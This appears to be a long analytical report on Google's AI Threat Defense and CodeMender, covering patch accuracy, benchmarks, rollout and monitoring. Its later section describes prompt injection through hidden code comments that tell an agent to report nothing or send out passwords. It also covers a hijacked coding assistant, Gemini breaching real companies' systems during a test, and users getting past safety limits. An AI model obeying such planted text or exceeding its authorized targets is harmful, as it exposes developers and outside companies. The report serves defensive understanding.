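These percentages depend on the quality of the agent as well as the checks. Suppose the checks pass every correct patch and 80% of wrong ones. If an agent gets 50 of 100 patches right, the checks pass those 50 and 40 of the wrong ones, so 44% of the passing patches are wrong. If a better agent gets 90 right, the checks pass those 90 and 8 wrong ones, and the share falls to 8%. CodeMender's newer models have therefore probably made its passing patches more reliable, even if its checks have not changed, but measuring by how much would require testing CodeMender.

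### How human patches compare

Programmers also write faulty security patches, so it would be unfair to compare these agents with a perfect programmer. *SoK* (2025), a separate survey of automated repair that shares its short title with the DARPA study, cites earlier research in which about 12% of security patches were defective. About 7% did not fully fix the flaw, and 5% introduced a new one.

Iranmanesh and colleagues checked more thoroughly and found more problems. They showed that the projects' official fixes for 40 of the 101 flaws they studied left gaps. Projects later closed 14 of these gaps, one of them nine and a half years after the original fix.

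P2Patch sometimes did better than the official fixes. Where the researchers had found gaps in those fixes, its patches blocked an average of 62.5% of the attacks that got past the official ones, compared with 42.1% for patches that an agent wrote in a single attempt. The loop cost an average of $2.09 per flaw, compared with $0.45 for the single attempt. For a flaw in a public checkout page, an extra $1.64 is very little to pay for a second attack on the patch. Google Cloud's documented steps for `cm fix` don't include a second attack, but a customer could have another agent or a security tester carry it out.

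### The results and costs of DARPA's competition

The final of the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, tested whether AI systems could find and patch flaws without human help. Seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on widely used open-source programs. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. Most of the flaws were new ones that the organizers had based on earlier flaws, so the models could not recall the answers. The organizers checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition, according to PatchIsland.

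The table uses Zhang and colleagues' figures for each team's patches, accuracy and spending. The last column is total spending divided by the number of correct patches.

| Team, in order of final score | Patches submitted, without duplicates | Correct | Total spending | Spending per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 (84%) | $103,300 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 (79%) | $39,600 | $2,100 |
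| Theori | 63 | 20 (32%) | $31,800 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 (23%) | $75,400 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 (100%) | $57,800 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 (75%) | $39,800 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 (33%) | $7,800 | $7,800 |

Together, the teams submitted 202 patches, of which 99 (49%) were correct. They often patched the same flaws, so this does not mean they fixed 99 different ones. The overall rate somewhat understates how well the technology worked, because Theori and Fuzzing Brain each sent bursts of bad patches for one or two programs. The teams also found 25 previously unknown flaws in real software and patched 12 of them.

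The more accurate teams generally tested patches against several exploits rather than just one, fuzzed the patched program to find new crashes, or had a language model criticize the patch. Shellphish fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and none of the 11 patches it submitted were wrong, but that is too few to show that fuzzing was the reason. CodeMender may not use fuzzing or a language model judge on every patch.

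Spending per correct patch overstates the cost of a repair, because most teams also spent heavily on searching for flaws. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code was given the exploits and correctly fixed 33 flaws for $119.53 in model costs, or $3.62 each. Reviewing its patches took one person-week, which at almost any salary costs several times as much as generating them.

### Why the same agent scores 59% or 97%

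In three patching tests, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of tasks on an older benchmark of 300 public flaws, 83.9% on PatchEval-Verified and 59.2% on PatchBench. A company that saw only one of these scores could badly misjudge how far to trust the agent.

Much of the difference comes from how the benchmarks check a patch. The oldest one replays a single exploit, so a patch that blocks only that exploit passes. PatchEval-Verified covers 230 flaws. The original *PATCHEVAL* (2025) drew its tasks from Python, JavaScript and Go programs, and acknowledges that a patch may pass all the benchmark's tests without fixing the flaw. PatchBench has both stricter checks and harder flaws, so its lower score can't be divided between the two.

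Checks can also be too strict. The benchmark's project page, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2025), says that some of the original tests accepted only one particular fix and rejected other valid ones. The researchers rewrote those tests in July 2026. Some older studies may therefore have underestimated agents.

Memorization can have the opposite effect, because models may have seen the fixes for public flaws in training. On the older benchmark, Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of the patches from three agents closely resembled the developers' own. Similarity doesn't prove copying, since two programmers might add the same missing check. But the share fell almost to zero when the researchers moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code.

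An agent that does well on famous open-source flaws may do worse on a company's private code that no model should have seen in training, such as an online shop's checkout service.

### Which flaws agents repair well

Agents do best when the mistake is close to where the program crashes and has a standard fix. For the DARPA flaws, even the two simple agents could add a missing buffer-size check, handle an empty value or turn off a dangerous setting in an XML parser. When one program had the same memory error in five places, some teams' systems recognized the pattern and fixed instances for which they had no exploit.

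AI-written patches are much less reliable when the cause of a bug is far from its symptom. Shen and colleagues give an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler, which translates a program into simpler instructions, should have packed a long list of values into one array, but a wrong number in the compiler's code sometimes prevented this. The part of mruby that runs the instructions still expected an array, so it read the wrong memory.

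The developers corrected the number in the compiler. The agent instead added a check at the point of the crash, which stopped the known exploit. Similar code elsewhere could still crash, and in some cases mruby would now continue with the wrong values without warning. This kind of local check was the most common failure among Codex's patches, found in 41 of the 81 that stopped the exploit but failed later checks.

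Agents can also remove too much code. In a program that analyzes network traffic, one agent stopped an overflow by deleting the whole feature that contained it. A company might not notice the deletion if its tests never used that feature.

The type of flaw is a limited guide to whether AI can fix it, because results for the same type can differ between studies. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), a study of 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java flaws, reports a fix rate of 45% for infinite loops and 0% for faulty input validation. But in the DARPA final, none of the seven teams fixed any of four infinite loops in Java programs, and neither did the two simple agents. A program stuck in a loop often gives little information about where the mistake is, and agents sometimes just limited the number of repetitions. The loops in the first study may have been easier to trace.

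Both studies support closer review of some patches. *Why LLMs Fail* found that 51.4% of patches used the wrong repair strategy, while only 13.2% failed to compile. A compiler therefore catches only a small share of the faulty patches, and reviewers should first check whether a patch changes the right part of the program.

There is less evidence on how reliably AI patches flaws like the missing ownership check on invoices. PatchBench uses only C and C++ flaws that cause a detectable memory or similar error, and most of the DARPA flaws were also in C. A missing permission check usually causes no crash. Such flaws made up more than half of the Red Agent's findings in one month of Wiz's data, so this gap in the evidence is significant for Google's customers.

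### Testing CodeMender itself

Nobody outside Google seems to have published a test of CodeMender's patches. PatchBench did not include it, and none of the seven DARPA finalists used it. Google reported a score on CWE-Bench, another company's benchmark, but attributed it to the model and did not say whether the model ran inside CodeMender. People outside Google reviewed the accepted open-source fixes, but Google first chose which patches to send.

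In October 2025, Popa and Flynn said they planned to publish technical papers on CodeMender in the coming months. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel cited no such papers when they announced the preview in July 2026. A useful paper would report how many flaws CodeMender tried to fix, how many patches passed its checks, and how many of those an independent reviewer judged correct.

Until then, customers can test CodeMender's repairs on old versions of their own programs, as they can with its scans. The developers of the invoicing program could ask CodeMender to patch 20 flaws they have since fixed, without giving it access to their fixes. They would then check its patches by running the tests they wrote for their own fixes, trying new exploits and reading the code.

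Testing patches for 20 flaws would be enough to expose a serious problem, but not to show that the patches are safe to accept without review. If 14% of CodeMender's passing patches were wrong, the chance that 20 of them would all be correct is 0.86^20, or about 5%. Even a perfect result would therefore not rule out an error rate above 10%.

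## From an approved patch to a protected live system

A correct patch protects nobody until it is running on the machines that attackers can reach. The repair stage ends with what Google Cloud's e-book calls "1-Click Deployment", in which a developer reviews CodeMender's pull request and clicks to deploy the change. What happens next depends on the release system at the developer's company.

### Release, canary and rollback

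Once a reviewer approves a patch, the company builds a new version of the program and runs its larger tests. Many companies release on a fixed schedule, so a finished patch may wait for days. The company first installs the new version on a few machines (a *canary deployment*) and compares their errors with those on the other machines. If the new version seems to work well there, the company installs it on the rest. If not, the company returns to the old version (a *rollback*).

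Suppose the online shop has 20 web servers and installs the fix for its parcel-tracking page on one of them, the canary. The patch accidentally blocks a small delivery company that accounts for one tracking request in 1,000. If the canary handles 500 requests, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. After 2,000 requests it is about 86%. A longer trial is more likely to reveal the fault, but it also leaves the other 19 servers open to attack for longer.

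A rollback also restores the flaw, so the shop needs a stopgap ready, such as switching off the tracking page while developers correct the patch.

Google Cloud recommends automating canaries and rollbacks and removing manual steps once testing is complete, but it does not recommend removing the reviewer. Two weeks before the launch, Vinod D'Souza of Google Cloud's security office and Anthony Belfiore, Wiz's chief strategy officer, wrote in *How Google + Wiz changes multicloud strategy for CISOs* (2026) that fully autonomous fixing was "not yet ready for prime time" because an automated fix could cause an outage.

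### When ten days become ten minutes

In the May announcement, deSouza said the repair stage aims to shrink the time to remediate "from weeks to minutes". The table measures two of the shop's flaws against that goal, assuming that AI cuts the time to write each patch from ten days to ten minutes and changes nothing else. One flaw is in the tracking page, which is the shop's own code. The other is in the invoicing program, which comes from another company. That company took 49 days to release its patch, and the shop took another 43 days to install it.

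| Step | Tracking page | Invoicing program |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw and assign a developer | 3 days | 9 days |
| Write the patch | 10 days, cut to 10 minutes | 10 days, cut to 10 minutes |
| Review and test | 2 days | 20 days |
| Wait for the next release | 4 days | 10 days |
| Install on all the shop's servers | 2 days | 43 days |
| Total before | 21 days | 92 days |
| Total after | 11 days | 82 days |

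The shop fixes its own page in about half the time, but the invoicing repair is only 11% faster. Even writing a patch instantly can cut the total repair time by no more than the share spent writing it.

For the invoicing program, a faster patch does not shorten the period of greatest danger, when thieves have a working exploit and the shop has not yet installed the patch. In the original example, that period lasted 39 days. With the faster patch, the maker releases on February 20, the thieves have an exploit on February 24, and the shop installs the patch on April 4, still 39 days later. The earlier release helps only if somebody would otherwise have found the flaw without the patch.

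The assumption that nothing else changes slightly understates how much time Google's tools could save. The Green Agent could find the right developer in minutes, and CodeMender runs some of the tests itself. For an urgent flaw in its own code, a well-prepared company might need an hour and a half: 10 minutes for the patch, 20 for review, 15 for the build and tests, 30 for a canary release and 15 for the other servers. Most of the improvement over three weeks would come from release systems that the company had to build beforehand.

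Writing patches faster can also lengthen the wait for review. If CodeMender produces 40 patches on Monday morning and a company's only qualified reviewer can check eight a day, the last patch waits until Friday. Google's Viernickel quoted 20 to 70 days for developing, testing and approving a patch. That time includes this kind of waiting, so automating the writing removes only part of it.

### Software that other people make

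The shop has to wait for the maker's fix to the invoicing program because it does not have the source code. It has the source code of its open-source components, but a company that patches its own copy has to reapply the change to every later version, so installing the official fix usually makes more sense.

Google Cloud advises keeping a continuous inventory of these components and upgrading them regularly, even when there is no emergency. If version 4.9 of a component contains an urgent fix, a shop on version 4.8 has to test only one version's worth of changes, while a shop still on 4.1 has to test eight, any of which could break the checkout.

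The PHP flaws that Wiz disclosed on October 21, 2026 show how much this matters. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) explain in *PHP2Shell* that when PHP runs out of memory or meets another fatal error during a request, it can leave behind damaged data that a later request may use as if it were sound. With carefully built requests, an attacker can read passwords from the server's memory or run commands on the server without logging in. The flaws are in PHP itself, so a website could be vulnerable even if its own code had no flaws.

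Researchers at Wiz, OpenAI and the security startup Calif reported the PHP flaws, and AI models helped turn them into working exploits. Details leaked on October 20, and PHP released its fix a day earlier than planned, according to Pentest-Tools.com's guide *PHP2Shell* (2026). Each site then had to install the right version and restart PHP, because a running server keeps using the old code. PHP issued full releases only for versions 8.2 to 8.5. For 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, it published source code changes, which administrators could apply themselves or get in a package from their Linux distribution.

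Many sites were poorly placed to do this. At the time, 73% of PHP installations ran versions that were no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). An earlier survey, Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, found that only 30% of the WordPress sites that revealed their PHP version were on a current patch.

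Nearly a week after the fix, 11.2 million PHP services were running a fixed version and 32.5 million were not, according to Censys figures in Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Installation of the fix surged for two days and then fell sharply. The versions of more than 60 million other services were not visible. The count probably overstates the number of unpatched services somewhat, because Linux suppliers often add a fix without changing the version number.

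An agent like CodeMender might have helped a little. Tom's Hardware reported that PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years, but did not consider it urgent at first and debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. Writing code faster would not have settled that debate or installed the fix on any website.

Software makers that control the update system can speed up installation. In July, after a different critical flaw, WordPress forced automatic updates on affected sites. Wordfence, which sells a WordPress firewall, wrote in *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) that it expected most sites were no longer vulnerable as a result, but it did not give a count. Forced updates leave the site's owner no chance to try a canary first.

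### The cost of haste

On November 17, a National Security Agency (NSA) network for classified information went down. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed the PHP disclosure and said some systems did "not come back up" as expected. Several sources also linked the outage to PHP patching, according to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The NSA reported only a "temporary degradation" during scheduled maintenance and said its critical work continued.

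The NSA outage came during a series of failures at large organizations. The dates and explanations below come mainly from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. The details of the aviation failure come from CBS News.

| Date | Organization | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | Server upgrade failure, linked to a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
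| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Routine maintenance set off traffic that overwhelmed old routers |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug affecting internal hardware |
| November 17 | Apple | Internal update |
| November 17 | NSA | Security patching, according to Clayton |

The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack, and nobody has found a common cause. Senator Mark Warner saw "good reason to believe" that the disruptions were side effects of efforts to make systems safer, but there is good evidence for that only in the NSA's case. In TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026), the security executive Findlay Whitelaw says that timing alone does not establish a common cause.

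Two of the failures are still instructive about patching. A machine that does not restart is the kind of fault a canary reveals at once, provided the other machines are similar. Public accounts do not say whether the NSA tried the patch on a few systems first. Microsoft's defect was in a fix that it had begun installing in the summer, months before the outage, so a canary lasting hours or even weeks might have looked healthy. (Microsoft did not say whether that fix had anything to do with security.)

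None of this is a good reason to leave a flaw like PHP's unpatched, because strangers could then run commands on the server. US agencies told organizations that could not install the fix to take their systems offline. Wikipedia and the Internet Archive were among the sites that shut down temporarily. A planned shutdown is still an outage, but the company chooses when it starts and knows how to end it.

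### Watching for attacks when no patch is installed

Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit the PHP flaws on October 17, four days before the fix was released, Cybernews reported. The monitoring stage of AI Threat Defense is meant for attacks that come before a patch, and for old systems that will never get one.

Wiz Defend, Wiz's product for detecting attacks, collects evidence from records of changes to cloud settings, sign-in systems, running programs and network traffic, according to *Detect and respond to your security threats with Wiz and Google Cloud* (daxiao and Yan, 2025). The Blue Agent investigates the resulting alerts, and Google Security Operations adds data from sources outside the cloud, such as office firewalls and employees' computers.

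Suppose the shop still runs PHP 7.4, and an attacker uses one of the flaws:

1. Wiz's sensor sees the web server start a command shell, a program that accepts typed commands, and then request cloud credentials. Wiz Defend groups the two events into one threat.
2. The Blue Agent looks for an innocent explanation. It checks the shop's source code and recent changes, and finds nothing that should start a shell.
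3. The agent gives its verdict, its confidence and the evidence behind them.
4. The shop has set Wiz Workflows to act on high-confidence verdicts, so the software isolates the server and alerts the staff. Wiz lets customers choose whether a verdict notifies people or triggers containment.
5. Google Security Operations searches other systems for signs of the same attacker.

The second step matters because unusual behavior is often legitimate. In an example from Wiz's *Empower and Accelerate Your SOC with the Blue Agent*, an analyst reviews the agent's verdict on a high-severity alert and confirms that planned work triggered the alert. Isolating the machine automatically would have caused an outage at the shop.

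For the PHP flaws, Wiz offered customers with the sensor a ready-made rule that kills any process behaving like a typical exploit, but they had to turn it on. The rule may be less useful against an attacker who only reads the server's memory, because that attack doesn't have to start a suspicious process. Theft through the invoicing flaw would be even harder to detect. Google Security Operations can take in a program's own logs, but someone has to supply them and write a rule that detects when one account opens hundreds of other people's invoices.

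Google has an agent for writing such rules. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026) describes how it studies reports of new attacks, drafts detection rules and tests them on artificial records of an attack. In June, this agent and the agents for automated containment and for searching old records for intruders were in preview. The agent that investigates alerts was generally available. Google says this last agent had handled more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical investigation from 30 minutes to 60 seconds, but gives no error rate.

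Google had the rule-writing agent check Google's own defenses against an attack that spread through Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. The agent found that the existing rules caught the middle of the attack but missed the malicious installation script that let the attackers in and the final connection back to them. Google then wrote rules for these gaps, but a customer should assume that its own rules have gaps too.

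Monitoring also has to continue after the patch. Installing the PHP fix on October 28 would not remove an intruder who had broken in on October 22, or make stolen passwords useless. Cybernews advised administrators who had waited a week before patching to check their access logs and look for unexpected files.

### Morgan Stanley's 90 seconds

In July, deSouza cited the bank Morgan Stanley's "90-second resolution" as an example of machine-speed defense. According to the text below that phrase, the bank cut its mean time to *detect* threats from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Google Cloud's own summary of the case also describes the figure as detection time, so it cannot be compared with the 43 days that organizations typically take to install a patch.

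Google's figure of a 99.9% improvement is also wrong, or measures something else. Going from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is a cut of 96.7%. A 99.9% cut would bring the time below three seconds.

It is also unclear how much AI Threat Defense contributed to Morgan Stanley's 90-second detection time. The bank had given Wiz an innovation award before the platform existed, and deSouza wrote only that the bank's strategy aligned with the platform's principles. Fast detection is still valuable if the bank can contain an attack just as quickly, but Google did not report how long containment took.

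### Who decides

AI Threat Defense spans work that most large companies divide between security and engineering. The chief information security officer (CISO) answers for break-ins, while the chief information officer (CIO) or the head of engineering usually answers for outages. Montenegro and Ashley warned that if the CISO buys the platform, engineers must accept its effect on their tools, and if the CIO buys it, the security team must still check that it works.

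When a dangerous flaw appears at night, someone has to decide whether to shorten the canary, take the checkout offline or let the Blue Agent's verdict trigger the isolation of a server that is taking orders. If the security team can only open a ticket, and the engineer who can act is asleep, ten-minute patches will not help much. Google Cloud advises companies to settle roles and exceptions in advance, and to be able to act within minutes. The shop could name one person on call with authority to switch off any public page, and a second who can approve an emergency patch.

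*Why AI Threat Defense is the new boardroom baseline*, by Betz and Cade (2026) of Google Cloud's security office, advises boards to leave the execution to managers and watch whether the average time to get repairs into production is falling. That is a better measure than the time to write a patch, because CodeMender could shorten the time until a developer approves a pull request without protecting any servers.

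An average patching time can still hide a machine that was left exposed. If the shop patches 19 servers in one day and forgets the twentieth for 200 days, its average is about 11 days. A director would learn more by asking how many exposed machines are still unpatched and who owns each one.

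## Limits on the agents and on access to the strongest models

The agents in AI Threat Defense run exploits and edit code, so they can do damage by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated them. Attackers can also use the models to find flaws. To address these risks, Google mainly confines the agents and restricts who can use the strongest models.

### Instructions hidden in code

Prompt injection works because the language model receives CodeMender's instructions, the developer's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text. Training teaches the model to examine the file rather than follow instructions in it, but nothing guarantees that it will. Anyone who can add text to a repository can therefore try to give the agent instructions.

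Suppose the maker of the invoicing program copies open-source code for drawing PDFs into its project, and an attacker has hidden a comment in that code. The agent reads comments even though the compiler ignores them. In this one, the attacker has written that the security team has already approved the file and that reviewers should report nothing. If the agent follows that instruction, the scan misses any vulnerabilities in the file. An attacker might also use a comment to tell the agent to send the developer's passwords to another server, or to add a new weakness while it repairs an old one.

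A criminal group has already used prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and security scanners built on language models, according to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). The group, which Mandiant calls UNC6780, attacked companies through the software they depend on, and Mandiant responded to numerous break-ins by the group in March 2026. CodeMender is the same kind of tool, though it was not yet open to the public.

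Google reports that its Gemini 3.8 models resist prompt injection much better than earlier ones. But an attacker can plant the same text in many projects and needs only a few attempts to succeed, so something other than the model has to limit what a manipulated agent can do.

### What confines the agent

The main limit on the agent is the sandbox on the customer's machine. Until August 12 the sandbox was off by default, so the agent ran its commands directly on the developer's computer unless the developer turned it on, according to Google Cloud's older instructions.

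The sandbox now blocks outgoing internet connections, so a command to send passwords elsewhere would fail. It also hides the folders where developers usually keep cloud credentials. The agent can work only inside the project's folder, and it cannot change the code during a scan.

In another Mandiant case, an attacker hijacked an AI coding assistant on a developer's computer at a software company, and the assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. Once the package was installed, the attacker stole the developer's GitHub credentials and spread a worm through about 100 of the company's repositories. Keeping credentials and internet access away from the assistant would have made the attack much harder.

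A repository can also contain a settings file for CodeMender, which an attacker might use to try to turn off the protections. Google Cloud now lets such a file tighten the developer's security settings but not loosen them. This rule was not in the August instructions.

CodeMender also asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. It does not ask before running commands during an ordinary sandboxed scan, which is sensible because people stop reading requests that appear constantly. In Google Cloud's sample output, one job takes 14 steps, so a developer who verified 40 findings at that rate could face up to 560 requests.

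In an automated pipeline, nobody is there to answer CodeMender's questions, so it doesn't run the command. A company that wants unattended repairs therefore has to turn the questions off. This doesn't turn off the sandbox, which is a separate setting.

| Safeguard | Default in November 2026 | What depends on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Keeping it on. The Windows version is experimental |
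| Internet access | Blocked | Downloading components beforehand, so that the build works without it |
| Approval questions | On, except for commands in an ordinary scan | Reading them, and deciding whether pipelines can run without them |
| List of forbidden commands | Empty | Writing the list |
| Separate virtual machine | None | Setting it up and running CodeMender inside it |

A virtual machine is the strongest of these barriers because it runs its own complete operating system. The sandbox shares the kernel of the developer's operating system, so a kernel flaw might let a program escape. A company that tests kernel exploits has particular reason to use a virtual machine, because an exploit that works in the sandbox could attack the developer's computer. However, a virtual machine starts more slowly, uses more computing power and has no direct access to the tools on the developer's machine.

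Help Net Security reported in November that Google was adding isolated virtual machines and human checks on commands and file changes. Neither was entirely new, since Google Cloud's product page mentioned isolated virtual machines in July and the August instructions included approval questions. The November instructions describe separate settings for commands and file changes, which give customers finer control, but customers still have to set up the virtual machine themselves.

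### How Gemini entered three companies' systems

Even a separate machine does little to protect outsiders if it has open internet access. In May 2026, Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test conducted by Irregular, which evaluates AI models for security risks. Google confirmed this on September 18.

Gemini's task in the test was to retrieve information from a fictional company in a simulated network. But the company shared its name with a real one, and the test environment had internet access that Irregular had not intended, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had been involved in similar incidents.

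Google said Gemini misidentified the three systems as part of the authorized test and stopped when it found that they belonged to real companies. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider them misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions.

Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July. Google initially kept them from the public because they had caused no damage, and confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google said it had informed the three companies and federal authorities. It also compared the episode to a bug bounty, but the comparison is weak because companies that run bug bounties invite researchers to look for flaws in their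 systems and report them.

Google did not say which version of Gemini was involved. The test did not cover CodeMender or Wiz's Red Agent, but it is relevant to both because they also let a model carry out attacks that are supposed to stay within limits.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the instructions gave the models the simulated target's internal addresses. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real domain anyway, so telling an agent where to attack is not enough to keep it from targeting other systems.

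The failures were also hard to notice because they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, a tester who ran 5,000 simulations would have a 22% chance of at least one intrusion, but a random sample of 100 transcripts would have only a 0.5% chance of including one. Irregular found that intrusions are also hard to detect with automatic alarms, because a model doing exactly what the test requires already looks like an attacker. In a test that should be completely closed, treating any connection to an outside address as a fault would be simpler.

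Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need internet access because real attackers have it. CodeMender's customers may also be tempted to open the connection because their program downloads components while it builds. The sandbox cannot yet limit access to selected sites, so customers must allow all internet access or none. If the invoicing program's test settings still contain the address of a customer's live server, an exploit meant to read a test invoice might read a real one when the connection is open.

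The Red Agent needs a network connection because its job is to attack live systems from outside. A company should restrict it to a list of permitted addresses, enforced by software that the model cannot override, and check that the list is current before each test. If the online shop had let an old web address expire and a stranger had bought it, an agent working from an outdated list would attack the stranger's site.

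Someone also has to be responsible for each safeguard. A source told Sabin that the AI labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. Google's terms partly settle who is responsible for CodeMender, because customers who run it outside a sandbox do so at their own risk.

### When Gemini 4 blocks a request

None of these barriers stops a user who wants to attack someone else's software. To stop such users, Google relies partly on safety limits in the models, but these limits can also block defenders.

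*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one way to detect such requests. A *probe* is a small classifier that examines a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt, here for signs of a cyberattack. Combining probes with a language model that also judges the prompt gave the best accuracy while using little compute. The work used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Gemini 4's limits may work differently. Any such filter would still have difficulty distinguishing a developer testing the invoicing program from a thief planning to attack it, because both could send exactly the same request for an exploit.

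Google Cloud warns that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon may block requests to write exploits or verify flaws. If the customer doesn't have access to a cyber model, CodeMender automatically retries blocked requests with the ordinary 3.8 Flash, the default model. The job can then continue, but the default model does the hardest step, even if the customer chose Carbon for its ability. The ordinary 3.8 Flash also has safeguards against offensive use, and Google Cloud lists no other fallback if it refuses too.

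This is probably why Google Cloud recommends a cyber model for `cm verify`, which has to produce a working exploit. 3.8 Flash Cyber has looser restrictions on security work for users Google trusts, so the model should refuse fewer of these requests.

### Who can use the cyber models

Google began restricting its cyber models with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it announced on July 21 for governments and trusted partners. Popa and Flynn said the reason was "dual use", meaning the same abilities serve defense and attack. As an example, they said Google's researchers used the model to find several serious flaws in the company's systems in two hours, and the model then wrote an exploit that worked every time despite standard protections.

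TechRepublic pointed out in July that Google had not published its criteria for choosing partners. Google became more specific on September 2, when it launched the Fairwind Program with 3.8 Flash Cyber and more than 650 partners. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, listed the groups that get priority:

- governments and national cybersecurity authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure, including healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance
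- technology companies whose software many others depend on

Fairwind customers can now also use versions of Argon and Carbon for security work in CodeMender.

Applicants from these groups must also pass a Google check of their security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Partners may use the models only for defense and academic research, which can include authorized attack simulations and malware analysis. They must protect accounts with a phishing-resistant login method, track which employees use the models and how, and not share or resell access.

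Partners must also limit access to their internal cybersecurity, incident response and penetration testing teams. Penetration testers attack a company's systems with its permission. This restriction fits awkwardly with CodeMender, which Google presents as a tool for developers. A partner's developers outside those teams would have to use an ordinary model or ask the security team to run the job.

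### What ordinary customers lose

Any Google Cloud customer can still use AI Threat Defense, including CodeMender with Google's public models. The online shop could scan its checkout service and ask for a patch. But it is not in a priority group, and if it has no security team, nobody there would be allowed to use a cyber model.

The shop therefore gets a weaker scan, judging by Google's benchmarks. This gap may not last, since the public 3.7 Flash soon outscored July's restricted model.

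Safety blocks could be a more lasting disadvantage, because a more capable public model may refuse more often. In the earlier verification example, CodeMender proved 28 of 50 real flaws by exploiting them. If safety limits stopped a quarter of those exploits, it would prove only 21, and the other seven flaws might be dismissed. Google Cloud does not give a refusal rate, so customers would have to measure it on flaws they already know about.

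Google DeepMind and Wiz directly help some organizations outside the program through Scan for Good, in which security researchers use automated tools to check organizations with few security staff, though an ordinary shop would probably not qualify. Help Net Security reported that Scan for Good helped more than 50 public service organizations and infrastructure providers in its first month.

### Is the restriction worth it?

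The case for restricting access is that defenders get the models first. Flynn argues that this gives them an "adaptation window" to repair their systems before attackers get similar capabilities. If partners use that time to fix widely used software, everyone who installs the updates benefits. For example, the shop would be safer if the maker of its invoicing program had a cyber model, even if the shop never got one.

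Attackers also appear to want commercial models. Mandiant describes criminals who register accounts automatically and share them through relay servers, partly to get around safety limits. This suggests that limits on public models inconvenience criminals but do not keep them out. Background checks and records of who used a model should be harder to evade, but they are not foolproof, because 13,000 people would have access if each of 650 partners authorized 20 employees.

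The argument against limiting access is that attackers can use other models, while honest defenders obey the rules. Google's threat analysts did not believe that Gemini helped write the zero-day exploit they reported on May 11, so tighter limits on Gemini would probably not have prevented it.

In July, staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, asked commercial AI models to analyze records of a break-in by an AI agent that later reports linked to OpenAI. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records on the company's own systems.

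In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, complained that no leading AI company gave legitimate incident responders a verified way around safety limits. She did not object to the limits themselves. Fairwind partly addresses her complaint because it admits incident response teams. But a company that applies during a break-in may have to wait for a background check, so it should arrange access beforehand or have an open-weight model ready.

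Open-weight models also weaken the argument for restrictions, since Google cannot control who downloads them. If they were as good at finding flaws as Google's cyber models, the restrictions would mostly hold back defenders. Where Google's models are better, a delay could still protect people if the partners repair their software during it. Flynn promised to expand access but gave no date for opening the cyber models to everyone. The launch announcement also did not include the number of flaws the 650 partners had fixed, which would be a better measure of the head start than the number of partners.
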